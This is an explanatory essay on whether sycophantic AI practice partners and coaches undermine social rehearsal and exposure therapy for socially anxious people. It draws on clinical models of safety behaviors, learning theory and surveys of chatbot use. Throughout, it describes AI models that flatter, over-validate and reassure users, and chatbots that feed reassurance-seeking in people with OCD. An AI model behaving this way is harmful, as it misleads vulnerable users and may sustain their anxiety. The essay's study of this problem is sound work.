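# Why Sycophantic AI May Undermine Social Rehearsal for Anxious Users

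## Social anxiety, exposure therapy and AI practice partners

Social rehearsal means practising a social situation with a stand-in before facing it with the people involved. The stand-in can be a friend, a therapist, a mirror or, more recently, an AI chatbot. A chatbot has obvious appeal for someone who finds ordinary conversation frightening.

Suppose a woman on a purchasing team thinks her colleagues have picked the wrong supplier but is afraid to disagree with them. She expects that if she objects in Thursday's meeting, someone will snap at her and the others will decide she is difficult. On Wednesday evening she asks a chatbot to play the most forbidding of these colleagues, and she types out her objection. The chatbot, in character, thanks her for raising it and agrees that the supplier deserves a second look. She tries a clumsier version and gets a favorable reply to that too. By the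 tenth attempt she has a polished sentence and feels much calmer.

She may not have learned anything about how Thursday will go, because her colleague might snap at her and the chatbot, by default, was unlikely to. How much that difference matters depends on what keeps a fear like hers going and what treatment does to it.

### How social anxiety keeps itself going

Social anxiety disorder is a lasting fear of being judged or rejected by others, strong enough to cause distress or impair daily life. In *Understanding Social Anxiety Disorder in Adolescents and Improving Treatment Outcomes*, Leigh and Clark (2018) write that people with the disorder may dread talking to strangers, using the telephone or walking into a room where everyone else is already seated. They worry that they will blush, stumble over words or seem boring. About 12% of Americans have the disorder at some point in their lives.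 The average across countries is closer to 4%, according to survey data in *Technology-Mediated Sexual Interactions, Social Anxiety, and Sexual Wellbeing*.

Social anxiety disorder usually begins in adolescence and tends to persist. Leigh and Clark cite an American study that followed adults with anxiety disorders for 12 years. Those with social anxiety disorder had already had it for 19 years on average, and only 37% recovered during the study, compared with 82% of those with panic disorder without agoraphobia.

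A socially anxious person goes through many social situations every day, and nearly all of them turn out fine. In 1995 the psychologists David Clark and Adrian Wells proposed an explanation of why so much harmless experience doesn't wear the fear away.

Their model starts from the person's beliefs that she must meet a very high standard and that missing it will have serious consequences. *Treating social anxiety disorder remotely with cognitive therapy* (Warnock-Parkes, Wild and colleagues, 2020) gives "I must always be interesting" as an example of such a standard. Walking into a meeting activates these beliefs, and she predicts that she will come across badly and that people will reject her.

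Her attention then turns inward. She monitors her voice and her hot face, and she treats what she feels as evidence of what others see. Because her cheeks are burning, she assumes she must be bright red. She often pictures herself as if from across the room and assumes the picture is accurate. She hardly looks at her colleagues, so she misses the one who is nodding.

She also takes precautions. Clinicians call these safety behaviors, and Pacha (2026), in *Safety Behavior Fading for Social Anxiety*, repeats the definition that goes back to the psychologist Paul Salkovskis in 1991: any behavior that serves to avoid, escape or minimize a feared outcome. Everyday social examples are

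- avoiding eye contact,
- preparing topics of conversation in advance,
- rehearsing a sentence silently before saying it, and
- agreeing with whatever other people say.

*Sub-types of safety behaviours and their effects on social anxiety disorder* explains that when a social encounter goes well, a person who used a safety behavior credits the behavior instead of concluding that people find her acceptable as she is. She may think, for example, that a meeting went smoothly because she had memorized her lines. Her negative belief about how others see her therefore survives, a claim that clinical researchers have since tested experimentally. Some safety behaviors also make other people less friendly. Averted eyes and very short answers look like a lack of interest, and others cool in response, which seems to confirm the person's fear. Preparing topics is less likely to have this effect. On this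 model, its main fault is that it stops the person from finding out what would have happened without it.

After a social event, a socially anxious person reviews it in what Leigh and Clark call a post-mortem. It is rarely clear how a social event went, and she interprets the uncertainty negatively. She goes over the event for days, sometimes weeks. But she mostly remembers her own anxious feelings, because she was focused on them at the time, so she counts the event as another failure. Before the next event, the same memories add to her worry.

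Most of what the woman did on Wednesday evening was prepare what to say. That alone doesn't make the rehearsal harmful, since almost everyone prepares for awkward conversations and the definition depends on the behavior's purpose. But the most natural use of a chatbot before a difficult meeting is uncomfortably similar to something clinicians ask socially anxious patients to give up. Warnock-Parkes and colleagues describe a patient, Adam, who feared he would freeze if he had nothing prepared. As an exercise in not rehearsing, he phoned a local shop during a video session to ask about food deliveries.

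### What exposure therapy does

In exposure therapy, a person repeatedly and deliberately faces what they fear, whether in real life, by imagining it vividly or in virtual reality. Typically the therapist and client first rank the feared situations. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* includes the example of a socially anxious client, who might rank seeing two or three friends lowest and giving a public talk highest.

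Exposure is well established as a way to reduce anxiety, but researchers still dispute why it works. The two main explanations lead to different conclusions about whether practicing with an agreeable chatbot helps.

The older account is habituation, in which a response weakens when its trigger occurs repeatedly. *Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy for Treating Social Anxiety* (Chard and van Zalk, 2022) describes a version called emotional processing theory. In this theory, a frightened person expects the fear to stay high, and its fall is the corrective information that overwrites the old fear in memory. A therapist who works this way tracks the fear ratings. In one virtual-reality trial in the review, participants attended a job interview, returned clothes to a shop and went on a blind date, all with virtual characters. They rated their anxiety before, during and after each exercise, and repeated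 the exercise if their anxiety had not fallen.

By that standard the woman's evening went well, because she started tense and finished calm. But *Development of ‘learn to dare!’*, which describes an online treatment for anxious children, cites findings that a fall in fear during practice does not predict how anxious a person will be later. Fear that has faded in one setting also often returns in another, or with time, which is hard to explain by habituation.

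The newer account is inhibitory learning, which Michelle Craske and colleagues set out for therapists in 2014. On this view, exposure leaves the old association (objecting leads to humiliation) intact and builds a second one (objecting led to nothing much). *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD* describes the two as competing for retrieval, so how afraid the person is depends on which one comes to mind in the situation. Fear can therefore return when the person retrieves the old association instead of the new one.

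On this account, people form a strong safety memory when they expect danger and turn out to be wrong. The gap between what a person predicted and what happened is called expectancy violation. Therapists make it measurable by asking patients how likely they think a feared outcome is. In an example from Warnock-Parkes and colleagues, a patient is about to speak to a small group without preparing. The patient predicts a 60% chance that the others will find this boring, and expects bored listeners to roll their eyes or leave the chat early. The patient then speaks and watches what they do.

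Suppose the woman thinks there is an 80% chance that a colleague will snap at her on Thursday. When she objects, one colleague disagrees with her and another asks a question, but nobody snaps. Her prediction was far off, so next time she might say 40%. If someone had asked her on Wednesday how likely the chatbot was to snap, she might have said 5%. It didn't snap, as she expected, so there was almost nothing to learn from it.

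Her fears may not all be of that kind, though, and what a rehearsal can teach depends on which prediction frightens the user. If she was also 70% sure that she couldn't state her objection in a coherent sentence, then rehearsing with the chatbot did test that prediction in some way, and the prediction failed.

Expectancy violation is less well supported than its popularity suggests. *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy* (Hilleke, Lang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,376 exposure exercises by 268 patients with panic disorder and agoraphobia. The patients predicted how afraid they would become before each exercise and recorded how afraid they had been afterwards. They tended to predict too much fear, and this error hardly shrank or grew over the treatment. Patients whose expected fear came down improved most. Hilleke and colleagues conclude that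 symptoms can ease without any violation of excessive fear expectations.

This is a warning more than a refutation, because the patients had panic disorder and were predicting their own fear, not whether a colleague would snap. Hilleke and colleagues also discuss a study by Pittig and colleagues that did examine beliefs about catastrophe. In that study, violating an expectation did not by itself predict who got better, but it was necessary for changing what people expected, and that change was associated with better results. So a surprise probably helps to the extent that it changes what the person expects.

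One treatment for social anxiety complicates the idea that practice should progress from easy to hard. Leigh and Clark report that therapy based on the Clark and Wells model beat other active treatments, including exposure therapy, in randomized trials. Patients drop their safety behaviors and test a prediction on real people, and later they deliberately do the thing they fear. One patient, Clare, believed that people would reject her if she bored them, so she talked about household chores to a stranger on a video call. The therapy doesn't use a ranked list of fears, repetition until the anxiety drops, or social skills training. Clark is reporting on his own therapy, but Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence also recommends it as a first-line treatment.

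### Partner, coach and companion

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or the situation warrant. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to training on human preferences, in which people pick the answers they find more satisfying and the model learns to produce similar ones.

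How sycophancy affects social rehearsal depends on the AI's role. As a practice partner, it plays the other person in the conversation. As a coach, it plans the practice and comments on it, or helps with the wording. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI instead offer an ongoing relationship, and Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) presents them as a new kind of connection for people who find human company exhausting, unavailable or too risky.

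People move between these uses without noticing. The Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan told Time that users want "to get the words right before they risk the relationship". Some ask the AI to draft a text to a friend, which is coaching, and some rehearse the hard conversation itself. Others go over a social event with the AI afterward. For a socially anxious user, this review could easily become the post-mortem described in the Clark and Wells model.

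An overly agreeable AI coach gives poor advice because it tells the user that a clumsy sentence is fine. Coaching carries a risk even when the advice is good. The clinical psychologist Ashleigh Golden warned in The Next Web that asking an AI whether one's messages sound okay teaches a person to distrust their own instincts. An overly agreeable practice partner may do a different kind of harm by removing the chance of being snubbed, which is what the person fears, from the rehearsal.

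### How many people practise with AI

The best recent figures on practising conversations with AI come from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 conducted in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 40% had used it to practise conversations or social skills. The share was 35% among 9- to 12-year-olds and 50% among 16- and 17-year-olds. Since 86% of the children used AI, roughly a third of all children in this age range have practised this way. Most of them do so only occasionally, and about 15% of the AI users practise at least weekly.

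Children who struggle socially are more likely to practise with AI. Among AI users who found it very or pretty hard to make friends, 47% had practised with AI, compared with 37% of those who did not find it hard at all. Lonely children were also more likely to have done so than the rest, by about the same margin. Loneliness and difficulty making friends are not measures of social anxiety, and a ten-point gap is modest, but the pattern is consistent with socially anxious children being somewhat keener to practise with AI.

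An earlier Common Sense Media survey, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), reported a lower figure, with 18% of 1,060 teenagers using AI companions for conversation or social practice. The two figures don't show a trend, because the 2025 question was about companions and the 2026 question was about AI of any kind. The wording of the question matters. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reported that only 16% of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation.

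Robb and Mann also found that 39% of teenagers who had used AI companions said they had applied skills practised there in real life, most often for starting conversations. This figure is better read as another rough count of how many practise than as a success rate. Another 60% said they did not practise social skills with companions at all, so a 39% success rate would mean that nearly everyone who practised went on to use the skill, which is implausible. The published list of answers also has no option for a teenager who practised something and never used it.

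Adults seem to want coaching more than role-play. *The Rise of AI Companions*, a May 2026 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, covers the 27% of American adult internet users who turn to AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Only 17% of this group, or about one in twenty adult internet users, had used AI in the past six months to role-play situations they might face, but 53% said they turn to it for advice on handling difficult situations with other people. In written answers published alongside the survey, one respondent described running family scenarios with AI to stay calm when replying to relatives. After using AI, 73% of the group often or sometimes feel confident, and only 17% feel judged. However, 35% say their chatbot at times agrees with them too much.

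### The question and three answers to it

There are at least three positions on whether an AI practice partner that nearly always agrees can teach an anxious person that disagreement is survivable. The first is that it can't, because an agreeable AI acts as a safety behavior. It removes the feared outcome in advance, which leaves the fear intact and may give the user something new to depend on. The second is that gentle practice is a useful first step for people who would otherwise rehearse with nobody, and who can go on to harder conversations once they have managed an easy one. The third is that AI rehearsal is worthwhile if the partner can disagree, lose interest and refuse, since those are the moments the person needs to practise. No study appears to have tested directly whether sycophancy spoils social rehearsal for anxious users, so all three positions rely partly on research about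 AI models and partly on clinical research about human partners or much simpler virtual ones.

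## The argument that an agreeable AI acts as a safety behavior

The case against agreeable practice partners comes largely from clinicians who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have unwanted, distressing thoughts and perform rituals to relieve the distress, often by asking for reassurance. For example, a man who fears he left the stove on asks his wife whether she saw him turn it off, feels better, and soon asks again. Clinicians now see patients taking such questions to chatbots, and in 2026 several of them published explanations of how this could keep an anxiety disorder going.

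### Relief that doesn't last

Golden and Aboujaoude's *A transdiagnostic model for how general purpose AI chatbots can perpetuate OCD* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026) focuses on avoidance. The model is "transdiagnostic" because avoidance is common to OCD and the anxiety disorders. Someone who can't bear uncertainty asks a chatbot, the discomfort goes away, and the relief makes them more likely to ask next time. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which a behavior grows stronger because it removes something unpleasant. The person also gets no practice at leaving a question open and finding that nothing terrible follows.

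Elias Aboujaoude, a psychiatrist at Stanford, described two examples to Hepburn in *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?* One patient, a perfectionist, used to spend three or four hours planning a business trip, looking for the best route and price. With a chatbot the planning takes 10 to 12 hours, because there is always another option to compare and nobody objects. The other example is someone who keeps asking their partner about the stove. After three or four identical questions the partner stops answering, and asking again becomes embarrassing. Aboujaoude calls this friction, and chatbots don't provide it. People who get used to a chatbot's instant relief may also find that slower kinds of relief no longer calm them.

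Neither example involves social anxiety. *Understanding or undermining?* (Abbasi Jondani, 2026) comes closer, listing five patterns that unsupervised chatbot use might reinforce: putting off professional help, seeking too much reassurance, withdrawing from people, distorted thinking, and relying on the chatbot for decisions. On withdrawal, Abbasi Jondani argues, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Unsupervised AI chatbot use may unintentionally reinforce psychiatric symptoms*, that socially anxious people find others intimidating and unpredictable but have complete control over a chatbot. They can adjust it so that they never feel rejected or judged. They may then stop attempting harder relationships with people, and their social skills may decline.

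The evidence behind both papers is thin. Aboujaoude draws on patients in a specialist clinic. Abbasi Jondani tried out chatbots himself, writing as people with various psychological difficulties might, and told Dolan that the article was "a starting point rather than a conclusion". Their arguments are plausible hypotheses from people who know the disorders well.

### Therapeutic friction

*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) defines friction in a way researchers could measure. It starts from exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment for OCD. The patient faces whatever sets off the obsession, such as a door handle, and refrains from the usual ritual. This works only if the doubt lasts long enough for the patient to see what happens. The paper calls the discomfort, delay and uncertainty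 this requires "therapeutic friction".

In this argument, friction is a property of the patient's surroundings. Even a patient who can tolerate distress may learn nothing if something nearby answers every question as soon as it comes up.

How much friction a source of answers supplies depends on five properties:

- how fast it answers,
- how completely the answer settles the doubt,
- how closely the answer fits the particular fear,
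- what it costs to ask, and
- how many times one can ask before the source declines.

Suppose the woman on the purchasing team had phoned a friend on Wednesday evening to ask whether her colleague would be angry. The friend calls back after dinner and says it will probably be fine, which leaves some doubt. The friend has never met the colleague, so her answer is general. Asking her is slightly embarrassing, and by the third call the friend would like to talk about something else. A chatbot answers in seconds, sounds sure, and can address this colleague and this exact sentence. The woman can ask it forty times with almost no effort or embarrassment.

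Zaboski and colleagues propose three ways AI reduces friction. One is that chatbots may exaggerate reassurance until it becomes what ethologists call a supernormal stimulus. Herring gull chicks, for example, peck harder at an oversized painted beak than at a parent's real one. A patient who asks a relative for reassurance has to make do with one or two hesitant answers, but a chatbot user can rephrase the question or regenerate the reply until it matches the doubt exactly.

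Sycophancy affects the content of the replies. In their example, a patient asks whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV. A sycophantic model treats the worry as reasonable, lists some remote possibilities and adds soothing words. A therapist would have helped the patient find out that the fear was wrong, but the model's reply partly confirms it. In social anxiety, sycophancy could confirm the user's fear, as when an AI coach agrees with her gloomy view of a colleague, or seem to contradict it, as when a practice partner gives in to her objection.

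The last way an agreeable AI can act as a safety behavior is through accommodation, the clinical term for relatives answering ritual questions or helping a patient avoid things. When families do this, symptoms often get worse and treatment often works less well. But relatives get tired of it, and a therapist can enlist them in the treatment. A chatbot can take over their role without reliably recognizing the pattern, and a therapist can't involve it in the treatment.

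Zaboski and colleagues hold that a person who answered instantly, with certainty and without limit would do the same harm as a chatbot, and they don't claim that friction is good in itself. They expect the harm to vary by product, since a chatbot that hedges supplies less certainty. Users do report such differences. In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 Reddit posts about OCD and AI, 31 of which described compulsions that involved AI. One user wrote that ChatGPT had stopped answering reassurance questions altogether, while another wrote that AI had encouraged their compulsions. Barkhuff coded the posts alone and didn't sample them at random, so they show that these experiences can occur but can't establish how common they are.

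### Substitute, prop and reassurance

For a socially anxious person, an AI can serve avoidance in three ways, and each interferes with exposure at a different point.

When a user substitutes the AI for people, the feared situation never arises, so nothing can disprove the fear. This is Abbasi Jondani's worry about withdrawal. Zaboski and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical profile, the "Dependent Companion", who talks to an AI to avoid social risk. The clinical interview they are developing includes the question "Has going to it meant going to people less?" Heavy use alone doesn't count as displacement in their scoring, so a patient who talks to a chatbot all day but has given up nothing for it scores zero.

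When the AI serves as a prop, it helps with a real encounter by drafting replies or supplying a script. One person in Barkhuff's sample was anxious about writing to a supervisor and had ChatGPT phrase the emails. The supervisor still reads them and could still respond badly, so this is much closer to exposure. But if the supervisor responds kindly, the writer can credit ChatGPT's phrasing, just as others credit their memorized lines. Zaboski and colleagues nonetheless warn clinicians against removing help that a patient needs in order to function, including help with drafting emails.

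Anxious users can turn to an AI for reassurance both before and after a social encounter. An exposure therapist writing in Academy of CBT's *Assessing AI Use in CBT* has seen clients with social anxiety and OCD ask AI to predict outcomes and analyze social interactions. Before an encounter, the AI's answer seems to settle a prediction that the encounter would have tested. Afterwards, the person's own reading of the event is replaced by the judgment of an AI that didn't observe it. The therapist suggests that clients either resist asking or ask once and then deliberately avoid rehearsing or adjusting anything in response.

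Rehearsing with an agreeable partner combines these. The colleague's friendly reply on Wednesday evening reassures the woman, and the polished sentence is a prop for Thursday's meeting. If she then says nothing there, the rehearsal becomes a substitute for speaking.

### The arithmetic of a safe rehearsal

A rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 gives the argument a precise form. They were describing how animals learn that one event predicts another, and researchers have since applied the rule to exposure therapy:

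change in V = rate × (outcome − sum of V)

V is how strongly a cue predicts the feared outcome, and the sum covers every cue present. The outcome is 1 if the feared thing happens and 0 if it doesn't. The rate sets how fast learning happens. The part in brackets is the prediction error. *Dopamine* (Papalini, Beckers and Vervliet, 2020) identifies this error with expectancy violation in therapy.

The woman forecasts an 80% chance that someone will snap, so we can set her fear of objecting at 0.8. We can set the learning rate at 0.3, which *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones, 2022) uses in many of its simulations. If she objects to her real colleagues and nobody snaps, her fear changes by 0.3 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.24, falling from 0.8 to 0.56.

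The chatbot adds a second cue, her knowledge that it cannot reject her. Learning theorists call this a safety signal, a cue that predicts the absence of the feared outcome. Its V is negative, say −0.6. The two cues add up to 0.2, so her fear changes by 0.3 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.06, to 0.74. This drop is only a quarter of the previous one, although the chatbot was as pleasant as the real colleagues.

Repeating the rehearsal barely reduces her learned fear. The rule adjusts every cue that is present, so the safety signal also moves by 0.06, to −0.66. On the second attempt the two cues nearly cancel, and her learned fear falls by only 0.024. It never drops below 0.7, however often she rehearses. Ten successes with real colleagues and no safety signal would have reduced it to about 0.02. By her tenth rehearsal she feels calm because the cues add up to almost zero, but on Thursday, without the chatbot,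 she will feel a fear of about 0.7.

Psychologists call this effect protection from extinction. Extinction is the weakening of fear when a cue repeatedly arrives without harm. Paskewitz and colleagues point out that the place where exposure happens, and "perhaps even the therapist", can also become a safety signal. They use this to explain why the effects of exposure last better when it happens in several settings, because each change of setting removes the old signal and gives the person an error to learn from again.

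The original rule treats learning as the weakening of the old fear, which conflicts with the inhibitory-learning account. Papalini and colleagues describe a later version that fits that account and has a similar practical implication, that a small error builds little safety memory.

A safety signal may also give people a reason to come back to it. In *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans* (2024), 72 participants could press a key to avoid something unpleasant, and an aqua square appeared when they succeeded. The experimenters later showed them two new patterns, neither of which had led to anything bad. Participants pressed more for the pattern that produced the square. If the calm of a safe rehearsal works the same way, a user might keep rehearsing just to feel it.

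But the rehearsals did lower her fear slightly, from 0.8 to 0.7. If she speaks up on Thursday with no safety signal and nobody snaps, her fear falls by another 0.21. On these numbers, the rehearsals were nearly useless as exposure but did no damage. They would do harm only if she brought a safety signal into the meeting, perhaps the memorized sentence, or stayed silent because she no longer felt any need to speak.

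### Where the analogy is loose

In the laboratory, a safety signal is usually a colored shape that participants have learned to associate with the absence of an electric shock. Knowing that a chatbot can't reject you is different and may not affect fear in the same way. *Safety Learning in Anxiety, Pavlovian Conditioned Inhibition and COVID Concerns* (2022) describes two standard tests of a true safety signal. The signal should reduce fear of another threat it has never appeared with, and people should be slow to learn to fear the signal itself. Nobody appears to have run either test on a chatbot.

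A simpler possible explanation for a calm rehearsal is that the feared cues are missing. The woman is afraid of a particular face across a table, with other people watching, and a chat window contains none of that. Under the rule, people learn only about cues that are present, so she would learn little, just as she would if a safety signal were canceling her fear. But a more lifelike simulation would help if the cues are missing, whereas if the AI is acting as a safety signal, she needs a partner that might really say no.

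Something can also be comforting without being a safety signal. Hornstein, Fanselow and colleagues (2025), in *Images of social support reminders, but not learned safety signals*, ran two experiments with 32 people each. They first taught participants that a colored square meant no shock. They then paired pictures of a clock and a stool with shocks until both provoked fear, which they measured by sweat on the skin. Next, they stopped the shocks and showed one picture beside the square and the other beside a photo of the person who gave the participant the most support in daily life.

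Both the square and the photo calmed people while they were on the screen. When the experimenters took them away, fear returned for the picture that had appeared with the square, but not for the one that had appeared with the photo. The difference remained the next day, after three unannounced shocks, though in the second experiment the direct comparison fell just short of significance. In that experiment, the experimenters also asked people how strongly they expected a shock. People expected none when the square was present, but still expected one to some degree when the photo was. Hornstein and colleagues suggest that the photo made a shock seem easier to cope with but no less likely, although they haven't tested this.

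If that is right, warmth and safety are separate. An encouraging AI coach might act a little like the photo, while a practice partner that can't say no acts like the square. The comparison is hard to take much further, because the photos showed real people whom the participants had rated at least 7 out of 10 for support, and none of the participants had a history of mental illness. Participants also kept expecting shocks from both pictures after the photo and the square were gone. The photo's lasting benefit appeared in their skin responses but not in their stated expectations, which is awkward for any theory based on expectations alone.

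The rule also has known failures. It implies that presenting three feared cues together should produce more lasting learning than presenting two, but Paskewitz and colleagues cite an experiment that found the reverse. An early attempt to combine feared cues in exposure therapy also didn't succeed.

### From OCD to social anxiety

Zaboski and colleagues say that their case is strongest for OCD and weaker for related disorders. It is weakest for hair-pulling and skin-picking, where relief comes mainly from the act itself and a chatbot has little to add. They don't grade social anxiety disorder, which belongs to a different diagnostic class, but by their reasoning the case for it should be fairly strong. The closest disorder they grade is probably body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance. As in social anxiety, the person worries about how they look to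 others and asks for verdicts, and Zaboski and colleagues rate all three routes for body dysmorphic disorder as strong or moderate to strong.

Some evidence suggests that heavy reassurance seeking isn't unique to OCD. In *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017) interviewed 20 people and found only limited differences between OCD and health anxiety. They didn't interview anyone about social anxiety.

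OCD and social anxiety differ in a way that weakens the argument. A person with OCD who fears having harmed someone years ago may never get a final answer, so the asking has no natural end. Social fears are often about a scheduled event. The purchasing meeting takes place on Thursday whatever the chatbot said on Wednesday, and if the woman speaks, the people concerned will respond. Reassurance should do less harm when it comes before a real test than when it replaces one.

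Asking people for reassurance is a social risk, so someone who dreads seeming needy may rarely ask. A chatbot would remove that unusually high barrier, which could make the problem worse and also hide it from others. One person in Barkhuff's sample had moved their reassurance questions from friends to ChatGPT, and suspected that the friends took the silence as a sign of recovery.

Direct evidence on socially anxious users is scarce and mixed. An audit in Nature Medicine tested nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations and found that they can reinforce harmful patterns, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (2026). However, the simulated users had OCD or one of four other vulnerabilities, none of which was social anxiety. The case report *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (2026)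 describes a dependence that included seeking reassurance, whereas the woman with social phobia in another case report, *Conversation-based AI for anxiety disorders* (2024), credited ChatGPT's advice with her partial remission.

A study of Chinese adolescents that Nagata and colleagues cite supports the argument less well. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worsening mental health. This is still compatible with the argument, because a safety behavior is supposed to maintain anxiety and needn't increase it. But it counts against the stronger claim that chatbots make anxious people worse.

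Zaboski and colleagues also see a use for rehearsal, which they include among the things AI can make possible for a patient. They suggest four ways to tell a scaffold from reassurance. Someone using AI as a scaffold stops when the task is finished, rather than when it feels right. A scaffold does not test the feared outcome or remove the doubt. The skill should in time appear without the AI. And the practice should carry out a plan agreed with a clinician, if there is one, rather than seek a second opinion on it.

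They give the most weight to how a person decides when to stop. By that criterion, the woman's evening looks like a safety behavior if she stopped at the tenth attempt because she finally felt calm. If she had worked out two sentences, said them once and closed the laptop still unsure about Thursday, she would have used the chatbot as something closer to a scaffold.

### Results that would refute the argument

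Zaboski and colleagues state that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens inhibitory learning. They base their argument on the similarity between how chatbots and accommodating relatives behave. Outcome data from existing therapy chatbots are too limited to settle the question. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026), a meta-analysis, found no significant improvement in anxiety, but it pooled only eight studies for anxiety, and only one study in the review used exposure.

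What Zaboski and colleagues offer instead is six predictions, each with a result that would count against it.

| Prediction | Proposed test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The urge to seek certainty returns sooner after AI reassurance than after human reassurance | Compare matched episodes in the same person's daily life | The urge takes as long, or longer, to return after AI reassurance |
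| Speed, certainty, fit and repeatability cause the effect, whoever answers | Vary these properties while keeping the source the same | Varying them makes no graded difference, or the source still matters once they are equal |
| Sycophantic replies reduce expectancy violation | During a standard exposure, insert a validating or noncommittal reply between prediction and outcome | Expectations change about equally after either reply |
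| Cutting back AI reassurance helps about as much as cutting back family accommodation | Add limits on AI use to standard OCD treatment in a randomized trial | The limits add no benefit |
| AI use explains differences in treatment results that adherence doesn't | Follow patients weekly and adjust for homework and effort in sessions | No association remains after the adjustment |
| The purpose of AI use predicts treatment results better than the amount | Compare ratings of purpose with counts of queries and time | The counts predict as well or better |

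The prediction about sycophantic replies is the most relevant to social rehearsal, and researchers could easily adapt the test. Socially anxious volunteers would estimate how likely a group is to react badly to them, receive replies from either a validating or a noncommittal AI, then speak to the group and estimate again. If the estimates fell equally in both conditions, it would be hard to argue that AI validation blocks learning from real encounters.

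That experiment would test reassurance before an encounter, but the woman's practice partner was also supposed to serve as the encounter itself. Testing that claim would also require comparing volunteers whose practice partner might refuse with volunteers who know their partner will agree. The volunteers would have to rehearse and then estimate how the real group will react before meeting it, because the arithmetic predicts that the two kinds of practice will differ most at that point.

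## The argument for a gentle AI partner as a first step

For an anxious person who would otherwise not practice at all, rehearsing with an agreeable AI only has to be better than no rehearsal. The woman on the purchasing team may be such a person. Suppose she has sat through dozens of these meetings without objecting to anything, and has never told a doctor about her anxiety. Without the chatbot, she would rehearse with nobody and say nothing on Thursday. The case against agreeable AI instead compares easy rehearsal with a real meeting, which is better practice.

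The Rescorla-Wagner rule can model this, using the same invented numbers as before. An evening of easy rehearsals lowers her fear of objecting only from 0.8 to about 0.7. If she speaks only when her fear is below 0.75, that is enough for her to object, and a single objection that nobody snaps at lowers her fear to 0.49. But if she speaks only when it is below 0.6, she stays silent despite the rehearsals. The argument for gentleness therefore depends on many frightened people being close to the point of acting, and on easy practice carrying them past it.

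### Why so few people reach exposure therapy

Birrell, Prior and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment rates and delays for mental and substance use disorders*, estimate from a national survey that Australians with social anxiety disorder who eventually seek treatment take a median of 13 years to do so. Since the disorder usually starts in adolescence, that delay can last through university and into a career. They also project that more than two-thirds of people with the disorder will seek treatment at some point in their lives. *Potential Applications of Social Robots in Robot-Assisted Interventions for Social Anxiety* gives a lower figure of one half, commonly after 15 to 20 years. The reasons it lists include embarrassment, anticipatory anxiety and mistaking the disorder for ordinary shyness. By either estimate, at least half of people with the disorder eventually seek treatment, and a gentle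 practice partner might be most useful to them in the years before they do.

Those who do look for help may not find it. The median country has 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions*. *Effective Treatment for Mental and Substance Use Disorders in 21 Countries* (Vigo, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 6.9% of people with these disorders receive effective treatment. Neither figure is specific to social anxiety, but there is little reason to think socially anxious people, who dread asking for things, do better than average.

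Treatment also begins with a conversation with a stranger. In *Safety and Efficacy of Modular Digital Psychotherapy for Social Anxiety*, Garvert, McFadyen and colleagues (2025) point out that meeting a therapist can itself be one of the feared situations. They work for the company that makes Alena, a therapist-free app, so they have an interest in making this point, but patients describe the same thing. One person told Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support*, "I would even rehearse my words before meeting my therapist." This person valued chatbots as somewhere to talk without fear of judgment or rejection.

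The same study surveyed 159 adults. Of the 111 who showed signs of social anxiety, 59 had sought no help, and only nine had tried a chatbot for it. About 7% of those with severe or very severe symptoms ruled out using a chatbot for social anxiety in future, compared with 25% of those with no symptoms. This fits the argument for gentleness, although the two most severe groups contained only 41 people. The researchers also recruited through a university and invited people already interested in chatbots.

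Fewer people seem to refuse exposure outright than the argument sometimes implies. In *Patient Perceptions of In Vivo Versus Virtual Reality Exposures* (Levy, Nittas and Wray, 2023), 184 people with phobias or trauma-related disorders watched short videos about exposure in real life and in virtual reality. Afterwards, 82% were willing to try real-life exposure and 90% were willing to try virtual exposure, a difference of about 15 people. But most had already had some exposure therapy, so they may be braver or better informed than someone who has never told anybody about the problem. A dozen said they liked virtual exposure because it had no real-life consequences, which is much the same reason critics object to agreeable AI.

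Therapists are part of the shortage too. In a survey of 684 psychotherapists that Levy and colleagues cite, exposure featured in fewer than half of anxiety treatments. And when therapists do use it they generally start low on the patient's ranked list of fears. For a person who can't yet manage even the lowest item, a gentle AI partner could add a rung beneath it. (Some clinicians similarly tolerate a few safety behaviors early in treatment, a practice that researchers still argue about.)

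### VChatter's coach and partners

VChatter (Zhang, Tsang and Peng, 2024) puts this idea into practice more fully than most systems, giving socially anxious students a coach and several practice partners. The researchers first asked such students what they wanted, through a survey on a campus forum that received 36 replies. All the respondents completed the Liebowitz Social Anxiety Scale, which runs from 0 to 144, and 19 scored 60 or more, a level the researchers treat as clinically diagnosable.

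Thirty of the 36 saw some use in a virtual conversation partner and described the one they would like. Fourteen wanted it to be outgoing and gentle, seven wanted a good listener and six wanted patience. Zhang and colleagues built these traits into every character. This was a sensible way to get people to use the system, but a preference for gentleness shows what anxious people find bearable and is weak evidence of what would help them, because someone who fears being snubbed is unlikely to ask for a partner who might snub them.

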